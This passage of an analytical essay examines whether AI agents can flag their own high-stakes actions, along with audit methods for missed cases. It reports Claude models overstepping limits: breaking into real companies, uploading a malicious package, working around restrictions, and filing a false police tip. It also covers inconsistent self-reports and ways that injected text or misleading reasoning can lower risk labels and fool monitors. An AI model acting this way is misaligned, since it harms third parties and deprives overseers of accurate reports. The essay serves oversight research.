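- it reports this truthfully
- it keeps doing so when a flag costs it reward or delays its task

The share of high-stakes actions that a model flags is roughly the product of four rates, each measured on the cases where the earlier premises held. If every rate were 90%, the model would flag about 66% of these actions (0.9⁴). A blanket rule such as "flag every deletion" could raise that share, because a model can follow the rule without working out what a deletion would destroy.

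### Uncertainty and stakes

Many systems use a model's confidence to decide what a person should check, but the outputs a model is least sure of can differ from those where a mistake would do the most harm. Suppose a model is helping to write a leaflet for patients. It is 99.9% sure of a drug dose that would kill a patient if it were wrong, and 60% sure which of two fonts to use, where the wrong choice would cost $10 to fix. A system that sends the least confident outputs to a person first would put the font ahead of the dose.

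If the model's confidence is accurate and a death counts as a loss of $10 million, the expected loss is $10,000 for the dose and $4 for the font. A $5 review is therefore worth its cost for the dose but not for the font. A system that sent every answer below 95% confidence to a person would review the font and skip the dose.

Better calibration would not be enough for a model to flag its own high-stakes outputs, because confidence measures how likely an error is, not how much harm it would do. When a well-calibrated model assigns 99.9% confidence to its answers, 99.9% of them are right. If it chose doses for 10,000 patients at that level of confidence, and every wrong dose were fatal, about ten patients would get a fatal dose, and the model's confidence in those doses would be as high as in the rest.

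Stakes are in one way easier to judge than errors, because a model can flag a drug dose as high-stakes without detecting that the dose is wrong. It only has to recognize that the answer contains a dose someone may take. But the model may have no information about who will read the answer, and a dose that is harmless in a novel could be lethal on a hospital ward. In Kim and colleagues' medical system, each model gives a risk level and a separate confidence score, so the system doesn't treat a confident answer as a safe one.

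### Coding agents that label their own commands

Some coding agents already use self-flags to decide whether a person sees a command before it runs. OpenHands' *Security* describes how this works in a toolkit for building such agents. When the model writes a command that could change something, it also fills in a field called "security_risk". The program compares this label with a threshold without calling a model again, so the only judgement of the risk comes from the model that wrote the command.

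| Label | Typical actions | What happens by default |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Reading files, searching | The command runs |
| Medium | Editing files, calling other online services | The command runs |
| High | Deleting files, running system commands | The user has to approve it |
| Unknown | Complex or ambiguous commands | The user has to approve it |

OpenHands' developer guide, *Security & Action Confirmation*, is inconsistent about whether the analyser uses a separate language model. It lists one among the analyser's features, but elsewhere explains that the analyser "asks the model itself". It also warns that someone can manipulate the model and that encoding tricks can hide dangerous commands from it.

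A harmful action can run without approval even when its risk label is truthful. Under these definitions, submitting a web form probably counts as medium risk, whether to order a book or report a crime, so it would not need approval. A developer can lower the approval threshold to medium, but the user then also has to approve every file edit.

The guide also includes a demonstration in which the user asks the agent to print "hello world" and, in capital letters, to mark this as a high-risk action. Printing two words is harmless, so a high-risk label would reflect the user's request rather than the command's actual risk. An attacker could request a low-risk label in the same way by placing text in a web page.

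Cline's *Auto Approve & YOLO Mode* describes a similar arrangement in another coding agent. The model marks each command as safe or as requiring approval, without a fixed list of safe commands. If the user has switched on "Execute safe commands", commands marked safe run without a prompt. Cline recommends leaving that setting off until there is a specific reason to use it. It also lists commands that the model commonly treats as safe, but calls them "examples, not guarantees".

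One of those examples is "npm test", which normally checks whether a program works but runs whatever script the project has stored under the name "test". If someone had altered that script to delete files or upload passwords, the command would look the same, and an agent that had not read the script could honestly mark it as safe. Claude Code's auto mode does not depend on such labels, because a second model reviews the actions, as Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* explains.

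### What the models knew about their targets

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models had broken into other organisations' systems. All four happened during cybersecurity exercises in which Claude had to retrieve a hidden piece of text from a fictional target. Claude was told it had no internet access, but an error in the set-up had left it connected. Anthropic reran parts of the sessions to find out what the models had understood.

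Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise, because the company and the exercise shared a name and the model could reach the company's systems from the test network. It almost never questioned this assumption, and went on to download user data in bulk and delete records. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead significantly less often. So its mistake was about permission, which is also where auto mode's classifier most often goes wrong.

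An internal research model spent a long time testing whether the internet it could reach was real, and concluded that it was on a replica of the entire internet. When it later realised its mistake, it immediately stopped the attack it was carrying out. The model seems to have flagged its own high-stakes behaviour, though late. But when Anthropic reran the session, the model kept attacking in most of the reruns, so it may have been luck that it stopped the first time.

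In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library that supplies most Python software, and 15 systems installed it. One of those systems leaked login details, which the model used to get into a security company's database. Throughout the session, the model wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation.

Anthropic then showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the same responses from the network, one at a time and without the rest of the session. The copies were much more likely to read them as signs of a real system. Mythos 5 could therefore recognise the evidence, but it seems to have judged it more leniently after many hours of work on a task it still had to finish. A model deciding whether to flag its own output is in the same position.

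### Whether the reports were truthful

On 30 July Anthropic described the incidents it then knew about as closer to operational failures, because Claude had regularly called the internet a simulation. In September it regretted making "such strong claims about what Claude believed" based only on what Claude had said. In effect, Anthropic had put the incidents in too low a category because it largely trusted the account given by the models that caused them.

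In later experiments, Anthropic edited the Mythos 5 session to make it clearer that the internet was real. The model became more likely to mention possible harm but acted in much the same way, and it stood down only when the evidence was unambiguous. Its repeated claim that it believed it was in a simulation therefore doesn't explain its behaviour very well.

Anthropic also questioned Mythos 5 about its actions. The model sometimes acknowledged that they might have had real consequences, but its answers were inconsistent. It was more likely to acknowledge possible harm when told that no outside observer would see the answer. This is a bad sign for self-flags, because a flag is useful only if it reaches someone who could stop the task. Measurements of the model's internal activity also gave weak evidence that it was sometimes less certain than it said it was.

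All of this can happen without deliberate lying. A model can argue itself into a convenient conclusion and then report it sincerely, which Anthropic calls "biased reasoning". Training a model to report its conclusions truthfully won't help if the conclusions are wrong.

Some of the evidence is more encouraging. The internal research model admitted its bias when Anthropic questioned it, and Claude did not try to hide what it had done in any of the four incidents. But Anthropic has also described agents altering records, hiding a code change and mislabelling a transcript, and a model that mislabels a transcript could presumably mislabel a command too.

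These incidents can't show how often self-reports fail in ordinary work. Anthropic studied them because they had gone wrong. The exercises also called for attacks, and the models ran without the cybersecurity safeguards of released products. Tests may not give a reliable rate either, because a model may act differently when it recognises a test. Claude Mythos 5.2 apparently recognised that it was being tested in 43% of the audit transcripts discussed in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026).

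### When a flag gets in the way

Flagging an output during training can lower a model's reward, because a model that stops to ask may finish late or not at all. Staying silent scores higher when the expected penalty for silence is smaller than the reward lost by flagging. A provider tempted to choose too low a tier under the AI Act has a similar incentive. If flagging lowers the reward by 0.2 points and discovery lowers it by 1 point, training favours silence unless someone discovers more than 20% of unflagged high-stakes actions. The model doesn't have to make this calculation itself, because training strengthens whatever behaviour scored well.

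A developer can change a model's incentive to flag its dangerous actions by detecting more of them, penalising them more heavily or rewarding accurate flags. Rewarding every flag would train the model to flag everything. Rewarding only accurate flags requires a grader that can identify dangerous actions, and if the grader misses the same cases as the model, training will reinforce the model's failure to flag them.

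Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes what its models did on real websites during tests and internal work. It puts the cases into four groups:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form that Claude should not have submitted
- working around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
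- using services that shorten web addresses to get around limits on Claude's tool for fetching pages

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic found that the cases had minimal real-world impact and considers them significantly less severe than the break-ins.

Most of the behaviour was what Anthropic calls "persistence", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). When Claude can't complete a task as given, it "works around a restriction instead of stopping". An agent usually runs into a restriction before working around it. That gives it an obvious point to stop and report that it can't do the task as asked, which doesn't require a sophisticated sense of danger.

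The false tip to the Philadelphia police was a different kind of failure. On 18 July, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page belonged to a police site that collects information about unsolved murders, and Claude filled in its form, indicating that it might have information about one of the killings. As far as the published details show, no restriction prevented this. The model needed to recognise that this form, unlike most forms on random web pages, could send detectives after a false lead or raise a grieving family's hopes.

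The police learned of the tip on 7 October, 81 days later, when Anthropic told them. They found it in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that it had never reached investigators. The spam label, not a warning from the model, kept the tip from them. In another case that Fortune reports, Claude submitted forms to a government website when it should have stopped first. Pausing for approval would have delayed a test slightly and prevented the problem.

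A model also needs some way to act on its doubts. In the earliest of the four break-ins, from January 2026, a version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacked outside systems after it had been unable to abort its task. Anthropic has not yet investigated that case in depth, so it is uncertain whether being unable to abort contributed to the attack. A model's flag does little unless it pauses the work or reaches a person who can pause it. If an exercise accepts only a solution as an answer, the agent has no way to report a problem.

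### How often agents stop to ask

Agents ask for help in ordinary work. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 500,000 Claude Code sessions and found that Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. Users also interrupted Claude more on complex tasks, but that increase was smaller. Anthropic takes this as a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty.

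The reasons for stopping were mostly practical:

| Why Claude stopped | Share of stops |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To ask for missing passwords or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

Only the last of these closely resembles a self-flag, and it accounts for about one stop in nine. That figure may understate Claude's tendency to request approval, because Claude Code's default at the time required users to approve each action, so a separate request was often unnecessary.

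Complexity is also a poor measure of risk. One short command can wipe a database, while a very hard puzzle may put nobody at risk. Asking for help twice as often on complex tasks may also be far too little. Suppose an agent makes a serious mistake in one simple task in 1,000 and one complex task in 100, and asks for help on 5% of the simple tasks and 10% of the complex ones. The complex tasks are ten times as likely to involve a serious mistake, but the agent asks about them only twice as often.

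Anthropic warns that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that product features may affect how often it stops. Claude also sorted the stops by reason, so the study relies on a model's judgement of why the same company's model stopped. Most importantly, triage depends on sensitivity, here the share of harmful actions that Claude asked about first, and a count of stops doesn't measure that.

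Agents' requests for human review matter more when people approve fewer actions themselves. New users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users, so they were still paying attention. But they were more likely to step in after something had started to go wrong.

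The study found a similar pattern among companies that build their own products on Anthropic's models. People had some involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, but only 67% on highly complex ones. If the agent didn't report a problem, a person was therefore less likely to be there to notice it on the more complex tasks.

### The case for self-flags

Outside monitors often have too little context to judge an action. When Anthropic analysed 998,481 actions by its customers' agents, it could not tell whether the financial trades that Claude ordered had gone through, and it suspected that many apparent data thefts were tests. The agent would usually have more context, including its instructions, the files it has read and the replies it has received. It may also have guessed at something that looks certain from outside, such as which of two similarly named databases the user meant.

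A good self-flag would also spare the user many interruptions. Only 0.8% of the actions in Anthropic's sample appeared to be irreversible. An agent that flagged only those would interrupt its user once every 125 actions, and the user might read such rare requests more carefully than frequent ones. A label like OpenHands' also avoids the extra computation of running a separate monitor.

Training seems able to improve the behaviour that self-flags depend on. Anthropic trains Claude to ask questions when a task is ambiguous, and found that more alignment training reduced biased reasoning on a held-out test. When Anthropic recreated an exercise with no permitted solution, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1.

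Those results are hard to interpret because the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their environment was simulated. A model that behaves recklessly only in simulations does little damage. But Mythos 5 also stated that it was in a simulation when it was on the real internet, so such a statement is weak evidence of what the newer models would do there.

The experiment with separate copies of Mythos 5 weakens the argument from context, because those copies judged the evidence better than the acting model despite seeing less of the session. The rest of the session contained useful facts, but also a goal, a run of failed attempts and a theory that justified carrying on. More context can therefore give a model reasons to ignore danger as well as helping the model recognise it.

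A developer could therefore give the flagging job to a fresh copy of the model that has no task of its own. The copy would probably be less committed to finishing the task, but it would have the same gaps in knowledge as the original. It would also lack some of the context that made self-flags attractive. The developer could give it the full session, but then the original's arguments might persuade it. Asking for facts instead of a general risk label might also help, because answers to "Can anyone undo this?" and "Who will receive it?" are easier to check than a label of "low".

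### Flags that can only raise the tier

A developer can use a model's self-flags without fully trusting them by letting them raise a case's tier but never lower it. An action the model labels high-risk goes to review, while the other checks determine whether an action it labels low-risk is reviewed.

Suppose a separate check flags 80% of dangerous actions, the model flags 60%, and their errors are independent. The table shows the share of dangerous actions that goes to review under different rules, including in the worst case, where the model labels everything low-risk.

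| How the system uses the model's label | Model flags 60% | Model flags nothing |
|---|---|---|
| It relies on the label alone | 60% | 0% |
| A low label cancels the other check | 48% | 0% |
| It ignores the label | 80% | 80% |
| One-way rule | 92% | 80% |

If the model's low label can cancel the other check's flag, a case goes to review only when both flag it. Under the one-way rule either flag is enough, so the model can't reduce the share of dangerous actions that the other check sends to review. This holds whether the low label comes from a mistake, a biased judgement or an attacker's hidden instructions.

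The combined share of actions caught rises above 80% only if the model flags some that the other check misses. If the errors of the model and the other check had a correlation of 0.26, the figure that Gorbett and colleagues measured between model families, the two together would catch about 87%. If the model flagged none of the actions that the other check missed, the share would remain 80%.

OpenHands offers something close to the one-way rule. A developer can combine the model's own label with two fixed-rule checks, one for known dangerous commands and one for dangerous combinations, such as downloading a program and immediately running it. The system keeps the highest rating, so the user still has to approve a command that the fixed rules rate high and the model rates low. OpenHands chose the highest rating over an average because the checks examine the same input, so their errors are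 related.

Under the default settings, however, the model's label can still lower the tier. An "unknown" rating normally sends a command to the user, but the system discards that rating if any other check returns a definite one. If the fixed rules could not assess a command and the model labelled it low, the command would run without going to the user. A developer can prevent this with a setting that sends a command to the user whenever any check returns "unknown".

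A model can also lower a case's tier through its explanations. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event, and found they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led them to conclude that the environment was simulated. The reasoning had the same effect as a low-risk label, although the model had not applied one. A strict one-way rule would therefore have to cover explanations too. Auto mode's classifier does this by not reading them.

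A monitor that ignores an agent's explanations will raise more false alarms, because some of them are true. For example, the agent may have a good reason to delete a folder that looks important. A developer could have the monitor check the agent's reasoning only for signs of danger, such as a plan to get around a restriction, and ignore any reassurance in it. In practice, it may be hard to make a language model read a persuasive argument and disregard the reassuring parts.

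The rule can also overload reviewers. Take the hypothetical service with a million outputs a day, 100 of them high-stakes, and reviewers who catch 95% of those they see. A check with a sensitivity of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 1% would send them about 10,080 cases, and they would catch 76 of the high-stakes outputs. Adding a self-flag with a sensitivity of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 5% would increase the queue to about 59,600 cases. Reviewers would receive 92 of the 100 high-stakes outputs instead of 80, but only about one case in 650 would be high-stakes, down from one in 126.

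If the reviewers' catch rate fell below 83% as a result, they would catch fewer high-stakes outputs than before. The one-way rule therefore protects the sensitivity of triage but not the number of high-stakes outputs that reviewers catch. An over-cautious model could lower that number by accident, and a hostile one could do so deliberately by flagging thousands of harmless outputs to hide a high-stakes one. An operator can reduce the problem by giving self-flags a separate queue with a fixed share of the reviewers' time.

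The one-way rule has no effect when the model raises no flag. Unless another check flags the action, it goes ahead, and the operator can't tell from the missing flag whether the model detected no danger, misjudged it, or detected it and withheld the flag. An operator who took missing flags as reassurance, for example by reviewing agents less often when they raise few flags, would bring back the problem the rule was meant to remove. If Anthropic had applied the rule to Haiku 4.5 in July, the tip would still have gone to the police website unless the model or some other check had flagged the form.

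## How to find missed cases and give them a second route to review

An operator that reviews only flagged cases learns about its false alarms but not its misses. In the million-output example, reviewers read 10,089 outputs a day and confirm about 86 as high-stakes. Triage had flagged all 86, because reviewers saw only flagged outputs. Sensitivity calculated from these records would therefore be 100%, whether triage missed 10 high-stakes outputs a day, as it does here, or 1,000.

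Doctors call this problem *verification bias*. It arises when the patients who get a confirmatory test are mostly those whose screening test was positive. Begg and Greenes published a correction for it in 1983. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) explains the correction with an invented example. Of 500 patients, 100 have an abnormal scan, and 75 of those have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Only 40 of the 400 patients with normal scans have a biopsy, which finds cancer in five. If we count only the patients who had a biopsy, the scan detected 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%.

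The correction assumes that patients without a biopsy resemble those with the same scan result who had one. Biopsies found cancer in 5 of 40 patients with normal scans, which implies 50 cancers among all 400 such patients. They found cancer in 50 of 75 patients with abnormal scans, which implies about 67 among all 100. The scan therefore detects about 67 of 117 cancers, a sensitivity of only 57%. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found verification bias in 54% of 112 studies published in major medical journals.

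Machine-learning researchers use the term *selective labels* when an earlier decision determines which outcomes anyone can observe. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) credits the term to *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017). In the 2017 paper's example, a court learns whether a defendant will return for a hearing only if the judge grants bail. D'Amour encountered the problem while advising a lender that had repayment records only for the loans it had approved.

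The lender could see its misses, because bad loans default, but not how many good borrowers it had turned away. An AI operator that reviews flagged outputs has the opposite problem, because it can identify false alarms but not the bad outputs that were never flagged. An operator that blocks actions automatically may have both problems, since nobody finds out what a blocked action would have done.

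### Random audits and the rule of three

The simplest way to look for misses is to read a random sample of unflagged cases. Suppose that a share *p* of them are misses. The chance that a sample of *n* cases contains none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest miss rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean sample, an auditor can set that chance to 5%:

*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05*

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so:

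*p ≈ 3/n*

If an auditor finds no misses in *n* randomly chosen cases, the miss rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence, a result known as the rule of three.

Finding no high-stakes outputs in a sample of 3,000 unflagged outputs would put the rate of missed cases below 0.1%. Among 989,911 unflagged outputs, that could still mean about 990 missed cases a day. Triage flags only 90 high-stakes outputs a day, so its sensitivity could be as low as 8%.

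In the example, the true number of misses is 10 a day, or about one in 99,000 unflagged outputs. To have a 95% chance of finding one, an auditor would have to read about three times that many outputs, or 297,000, sampled over many days. (About 256,000 would be enough if they all came from one day, because the sample would then be a large share of a fixed set.) At a minute each, reading 297,000 outputs over 30 days would take 21 people, as many as the service needs to review its flagged outputs. This assumes that they recognise every miss they read. If they recognised only 70%, as the radiologists did in ordinary work, they would need to read about 424,000.

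Random audits need far fewer readings when misses are common. If 1% of unflagged cases were misses, 300 readings would give the same 95% chance of finding one. Random audits can also reveal kinds of danger that nobody had thought of, because the auditor doesn't have to decide in advance where to look.

Checking what happened after unflagged cases may take less work than reading more of them. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes a study of lung scans in which only 57 of 131 patients with normal or near-normal results had the definitive test. For the other 74, the researchers relied on whether evidence of a blood clot appeared later. An operator of coding agents could similarly check whether users restored deleted files or reversed changes soon after an unflagged action. But this check would miss harm that nobody noticed, such as a stolen password, which would make triage look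 better than it is.

### Planted cases

An operator can also insert known high-stakes cases into the traffic and count how many of them are flagged by triage. If the operator inserts 300 and triage flags them all, the rule of three puts its miss rate below about 1%. A few hundred cases are enough because each one tests sensitivity directly, while almost everything in a random sample is harmless.

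The result applies only to cases like the planted ones. Suppose the planted cases represent 80% of real dangers, and triage misses 1% of those. If it misses half of the other 20%, its overall miss rate is 10.8%, but a test with planted cases would measure only 1%. Claude Code's auto mode had a smaller gap of this kind, doing better on invented cases than on real ones.

An operator can ask people who have never seen the classifier's training examples to write some of the planted cases. It should also keep adding cases based on ones the classifier missed in real use. When the planted case is an agent's action, it has to look real without being able to do any damage, so realistic cases can take a lot of work to build.

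### Sampling by risk score

If triage gives each output a score, an auditor can read a larger share of the outputs that scored just below the cut-off for flagging. Suppose eight of the ten daily misses are among the 20,000 outputs just below the cut-off, and the other two are among the remaining 969,911. An auditor who reads 1,000 outputs from each group every day for 30 days should find about 12 misses. A purely random sample of 60,000 outputs over the same period would probably contain one or none.

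The auditor then has to correct for having looked harder in one place. Twelve misses in 60,000 readings would suggest about 200 misses a day if the sample were random. To get the right estimate, the auditor divides the number found in each group by the share of that group read:

*estimated misses = misses found ÷ share read*

The auditor read one in 20 of the near-threshold outputs, so the 12 misses found there represent an estimated 240 over the month, or eight a day. The medical example scaled five cancers up to 50 in the same way. This method works only if the score and chance alone determine which outputs the auditor reads. If staff added outputs that looked suspicious, the estimate would be too high. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* describes an extension to three screening tests, which could suit a service where any of several classifiers can send a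 case to review.

The estimate for low-scoring outputs is much less reliable. The auditor reads about one in 970 of them and will most likely find no misses. If the auditor found one, it would count as 970 misses over the month and raise the estimated total from eight a day to about 40. If the auditor found none, the upper limit for that group under the rule of three would still be 97 a day.

Cronin and Vickers found the same instability in medicine. In their example, if biopsies found one cancer instead of two among the 40 patients with normal scans, the corrected sensitivity would rise from 77% to 87%. They also examined a published study of a cervical cancer test, where a single missed case would have reduced the corrected sensitivity from the reported 100% to 70%. An auditor should therefore publish a range with the estimate. The auditor also should not treat sampling near the cut-off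 as a check on cases that triage confidently scored as safe.

An operator choosing between two triage steps may not need to estimate the total number of high-stakes cases. It can send each output to one of the two steps at random, so that both receive about the same number of these cases. If reviewers confirm 90 a day from the first step and 95 from the second, the second misses about five fewer a day, whatever the total. D'Amour describes Ben-Michael and colleagues' proof of this result for decisions such as bail. The operator would need about a month of data to distinguish a difference that small from chance.

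### Routes that bypass triage

Audits catch only the missed cases that the auditor reads. The rest need a route to review that doesn't depend on the original triage decision.

| Route | Main cost | Misses it can catch |
|---|---|---|
| Independent second classification | Doing the sorting twice | Careless or mistaken judgements |
| Complaints and incident reports | Staff to handle them, and harm that has already happened | Harm that someone notices and connects to the AI |
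| Staff whistleblowing | Risk to the person's career, and to confidential information | Deliberate under-classification and doubts kept inside a company |
| Public register | Paperwork for companies and search time for outsiders | Products that don't match their registered description |
| High tier when unsure | Extra reviews and safeguards for harmless cases | Cases that the sorter knows are doubtful |

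New York City's Local Law 144 has tested some of these routes. *Null Compliance* (2024) describes it as the first law in the world to require companies to conduct and publish bias audits of commercial algorithms. Like the AI Act, the law depends on an initial classification. It covers a hiring or promotion tool only if the employer relies on nothing else, gives the tool's output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule human judgement. An employer that decides it does none of these things does not publish an audit.

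In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published a review of how New York City enforced its AI hiring law. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city's consumer and worker protection agency had reviewed 32 companies' bias audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems. These may not all be violations, but the large difference suggests that the city missed many problems. The agency had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office, so the Comptroller's review may have found more because it was more thorough.

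Two independent checks can also provide a rough estimate of how many cases both have missed. Suppose that checks A and B each flag 90 high-stakes outputs, with 81 outputs on both lists. B flagged 81 of A's 90, which suggests that B catches 90% of all high-stakes outputs. B's own 90 would then be 90% of a total of 100. The two lists contain 99 different outputs between them, so about one escaped both. If A and B tend to miss the same outputs, this estimate will be too low. With a correlation of 0.26 between their misses, for example, the estimate would be about half an output a day when the true number was over three.

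A second classification cannot catch cases that nobody submitted. 100 Percent Bronx (2025), a blog that reposted the Comptroller's summary, reports that the city had particular trouble spotting violations when employers did not disclose their use of AI. Job applicants often did not know that a tool had screened them, so they had little reason to complain.

Complaints that people did make could also get lost. The Comptroller's auditors called the city's 311 hotline about AI hiring tools, and 75% of their calls never reached the agency. DLA Piper reports that the agency agreed to improve its complaint handling. Until it does, a low number of complaints is poor evidence that employers are following the law. Any operator could find such a fault with little effort by submitting a few test complaints.

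The AI Act gives complaints a clearer route. Under its July 2026 amendments, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the European Commission's AI Office can use its powers after a complaint, even before it opens an investigation. Incident reports are a weaker second route. Providers of high-risk systems must report serious incidents, but a provider that had wrongly exempted its recruitment tool would probably not think this duty applied to it.

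Employees can sometimes reveal that a case is in the wrong tier before anyone complains. They may know that a product's registered purpose is false, or that a developer's own researchers doubted a model's safety level. The anonymous channel in Anthropic's 2026 policy helps with honest disagreements inside the company, but a concern about the company's leaders may need to reach someone outside it. Staff can report only what they know about, so nobody at Anthropic could have reported the classifier gap during the eleven months it went unnoticed.

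Public registers let people outside a company search for mistakes, but they depend on honest reporting. New York City publishes an annual report on the algorithmic tools its agencies use. The city's technology office told City & State (2026) that the March 2026 edition documented a record number of tools. But according to a state audit that the magazine covered, the city relies on agencies to report their own tools. A longer list may therefore mean that agencies use more AI or only that they report more of it.

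Outsiders also find it hard to interpret missing entries. In a study described in Consumer Reports' *New Research*, researchers checked 267 employers for the documents that Local Law 144 requires and found 14 bias audits and 12 notices to applicants. The other employers might not have used an automated hiring tool, might have decided that the law did not cover theirs, or might have ignored the law. Most of the published audits were favourable, and the researchers suspected that employers had withheld unfavourable ones. A lawyer might advise a client that publishing evidence of discrimination is riskier than breaking the disclosure law. The AI Act's database could have a similar gap, since a provider that thinks its product is not on the high-risk list doesn't have to register it.

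If doubtful cases go to a high tier by default, nobody has to discover later that they were sorted too low. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. For single outputs, the extra work may well be worthwhile. Suppose the service in the million-output example also reviewed 10,000 outputs a day whose tier was uncertain, and these included five of the ten misses. At $5 a review, this would cost $50,000 a day. If reviewers still recognised 95% of high-stakes cases, they would catch almost five more a day. At $100,000 a miss, that would prevent about $475,000 in losses a day.

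A rule for doubtful cases works only if the triage system can detect when it is uncertain. Such a rule would probably not have stopped Claude Opus 4.7, which almost never questioned its belief that a real company was part of its exercise.

### Taking classification away from the interested party

A more radical remedy is to stop companies from classifying their own products and models. The argument is that audits and complaints correct only some of the errors caused by a conflict of interest, while outside classification would remove the conflict, because a company with no say over its tier would gain nothing from interpreting the rules in its own favor.

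The company must not be able to choose or dismiss the outside classifier. The contractors who scored chemical spills in Massachusetts were outsiders, but the companies responsible for the spills hired them.

The 2026 amendments to the AI Act contain a possible model. Some high-risk systems under the AI Office's supervision need an outside assessment before sale. The Commission assigns that work to an approved body, which acts on the Commission's behalf, and can take the work away if the body does it badly. The provider pays for the assessment. Currently, the assessment happens only after a system has entered the high-risk tier, so it can't catch a provider that wrongly stayed out. Lawmakers could use the same arrangement to check the classification itself.

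The most obvious objection is delay. When a national authority suspects a company that the AI Office supervises, the Office has up to four months to say whether it will act. A small company that had to wait that long for permission to sell a harmless document sorter could run out of money. A law could instead let the company sell its product at once under the high-risk rules, and drop those rules if the outside classifier agreed. Dangerous products would still face scrutiny during the wait, but companies selling harmless ones would have to pay for compliance in the meantime.

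Delaying each of an agent's actions by even a minute could make the agent useless. Outsiders could still choose the test cases and audit samples without classifying each action. SecureBio, for example, tested OpenAI's models with biology requests it had written.

Companies can also object that outsiders know less than they do. That is often true of new AI models, and New York's experience suggests that a public agency can do the job badly. But the Comptroller, also an outsider, found far more potential problems than the agency did in the same documents. Local Law 144 reviews are also much simpler than judging whether a model could help someone build a weapon. To judge that, an outside classifier would need the kind of access METR had during its eleven weeks at Anthropic, and probably more staff.

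Limited capacity is the hardest objection to answer. If checking one exemption under the AI Act took two weeks, checking 1,000 would keep about 44 inspectors busy for a year. The European Parliament and Council want the AI Office to have enough permanent technical staff, but leave the funding to the EU's normal budget process. The Office can recover its costs from companies that break the rules, but that doesn't pay for checks that find nothing wrong. Charging every applicant a fee could pay for more inspectors, but it would burden small companies most.

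Outside classification therefore seems most practical for a small number of high-stakes decisions, such as the safety level of a new frontier model. For thousands of ordinary products, an authority could classify a random sample to estimate how often providers get the tier wrong, and leave the rest to providers. This would cost a fraction of what classifying every product would.

### A checklist for auditing a triage step

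- Define a high-stakes case before looking at any results. Have two people label the same cases separately, and find out why they disagree.
- List the cases that never reach triage, such as undisclosed tools or model updates that skip testing.
- Read a random sample of unflagged cases. If it contains no misses, multiply 3/*n* by the number of unflagged cases to see how many misses could remain.
- Plant high-stakes cases, including some by people who don't know how the classifier works. Report the results separately for each kind of danger.
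- When sampling by score, record each case's chance of selection and correct for it. Give a range for the result.
- Send a test complaint and follow it until it reaches someone who can change the tier.
- Check whether each second route still works when the original tier is wrong.
- Find out who can lower a tier, who pays them, and whether anyone outside their control reviews the decision.
- Agree in advance what miss rate would force a change, and who has to make it.
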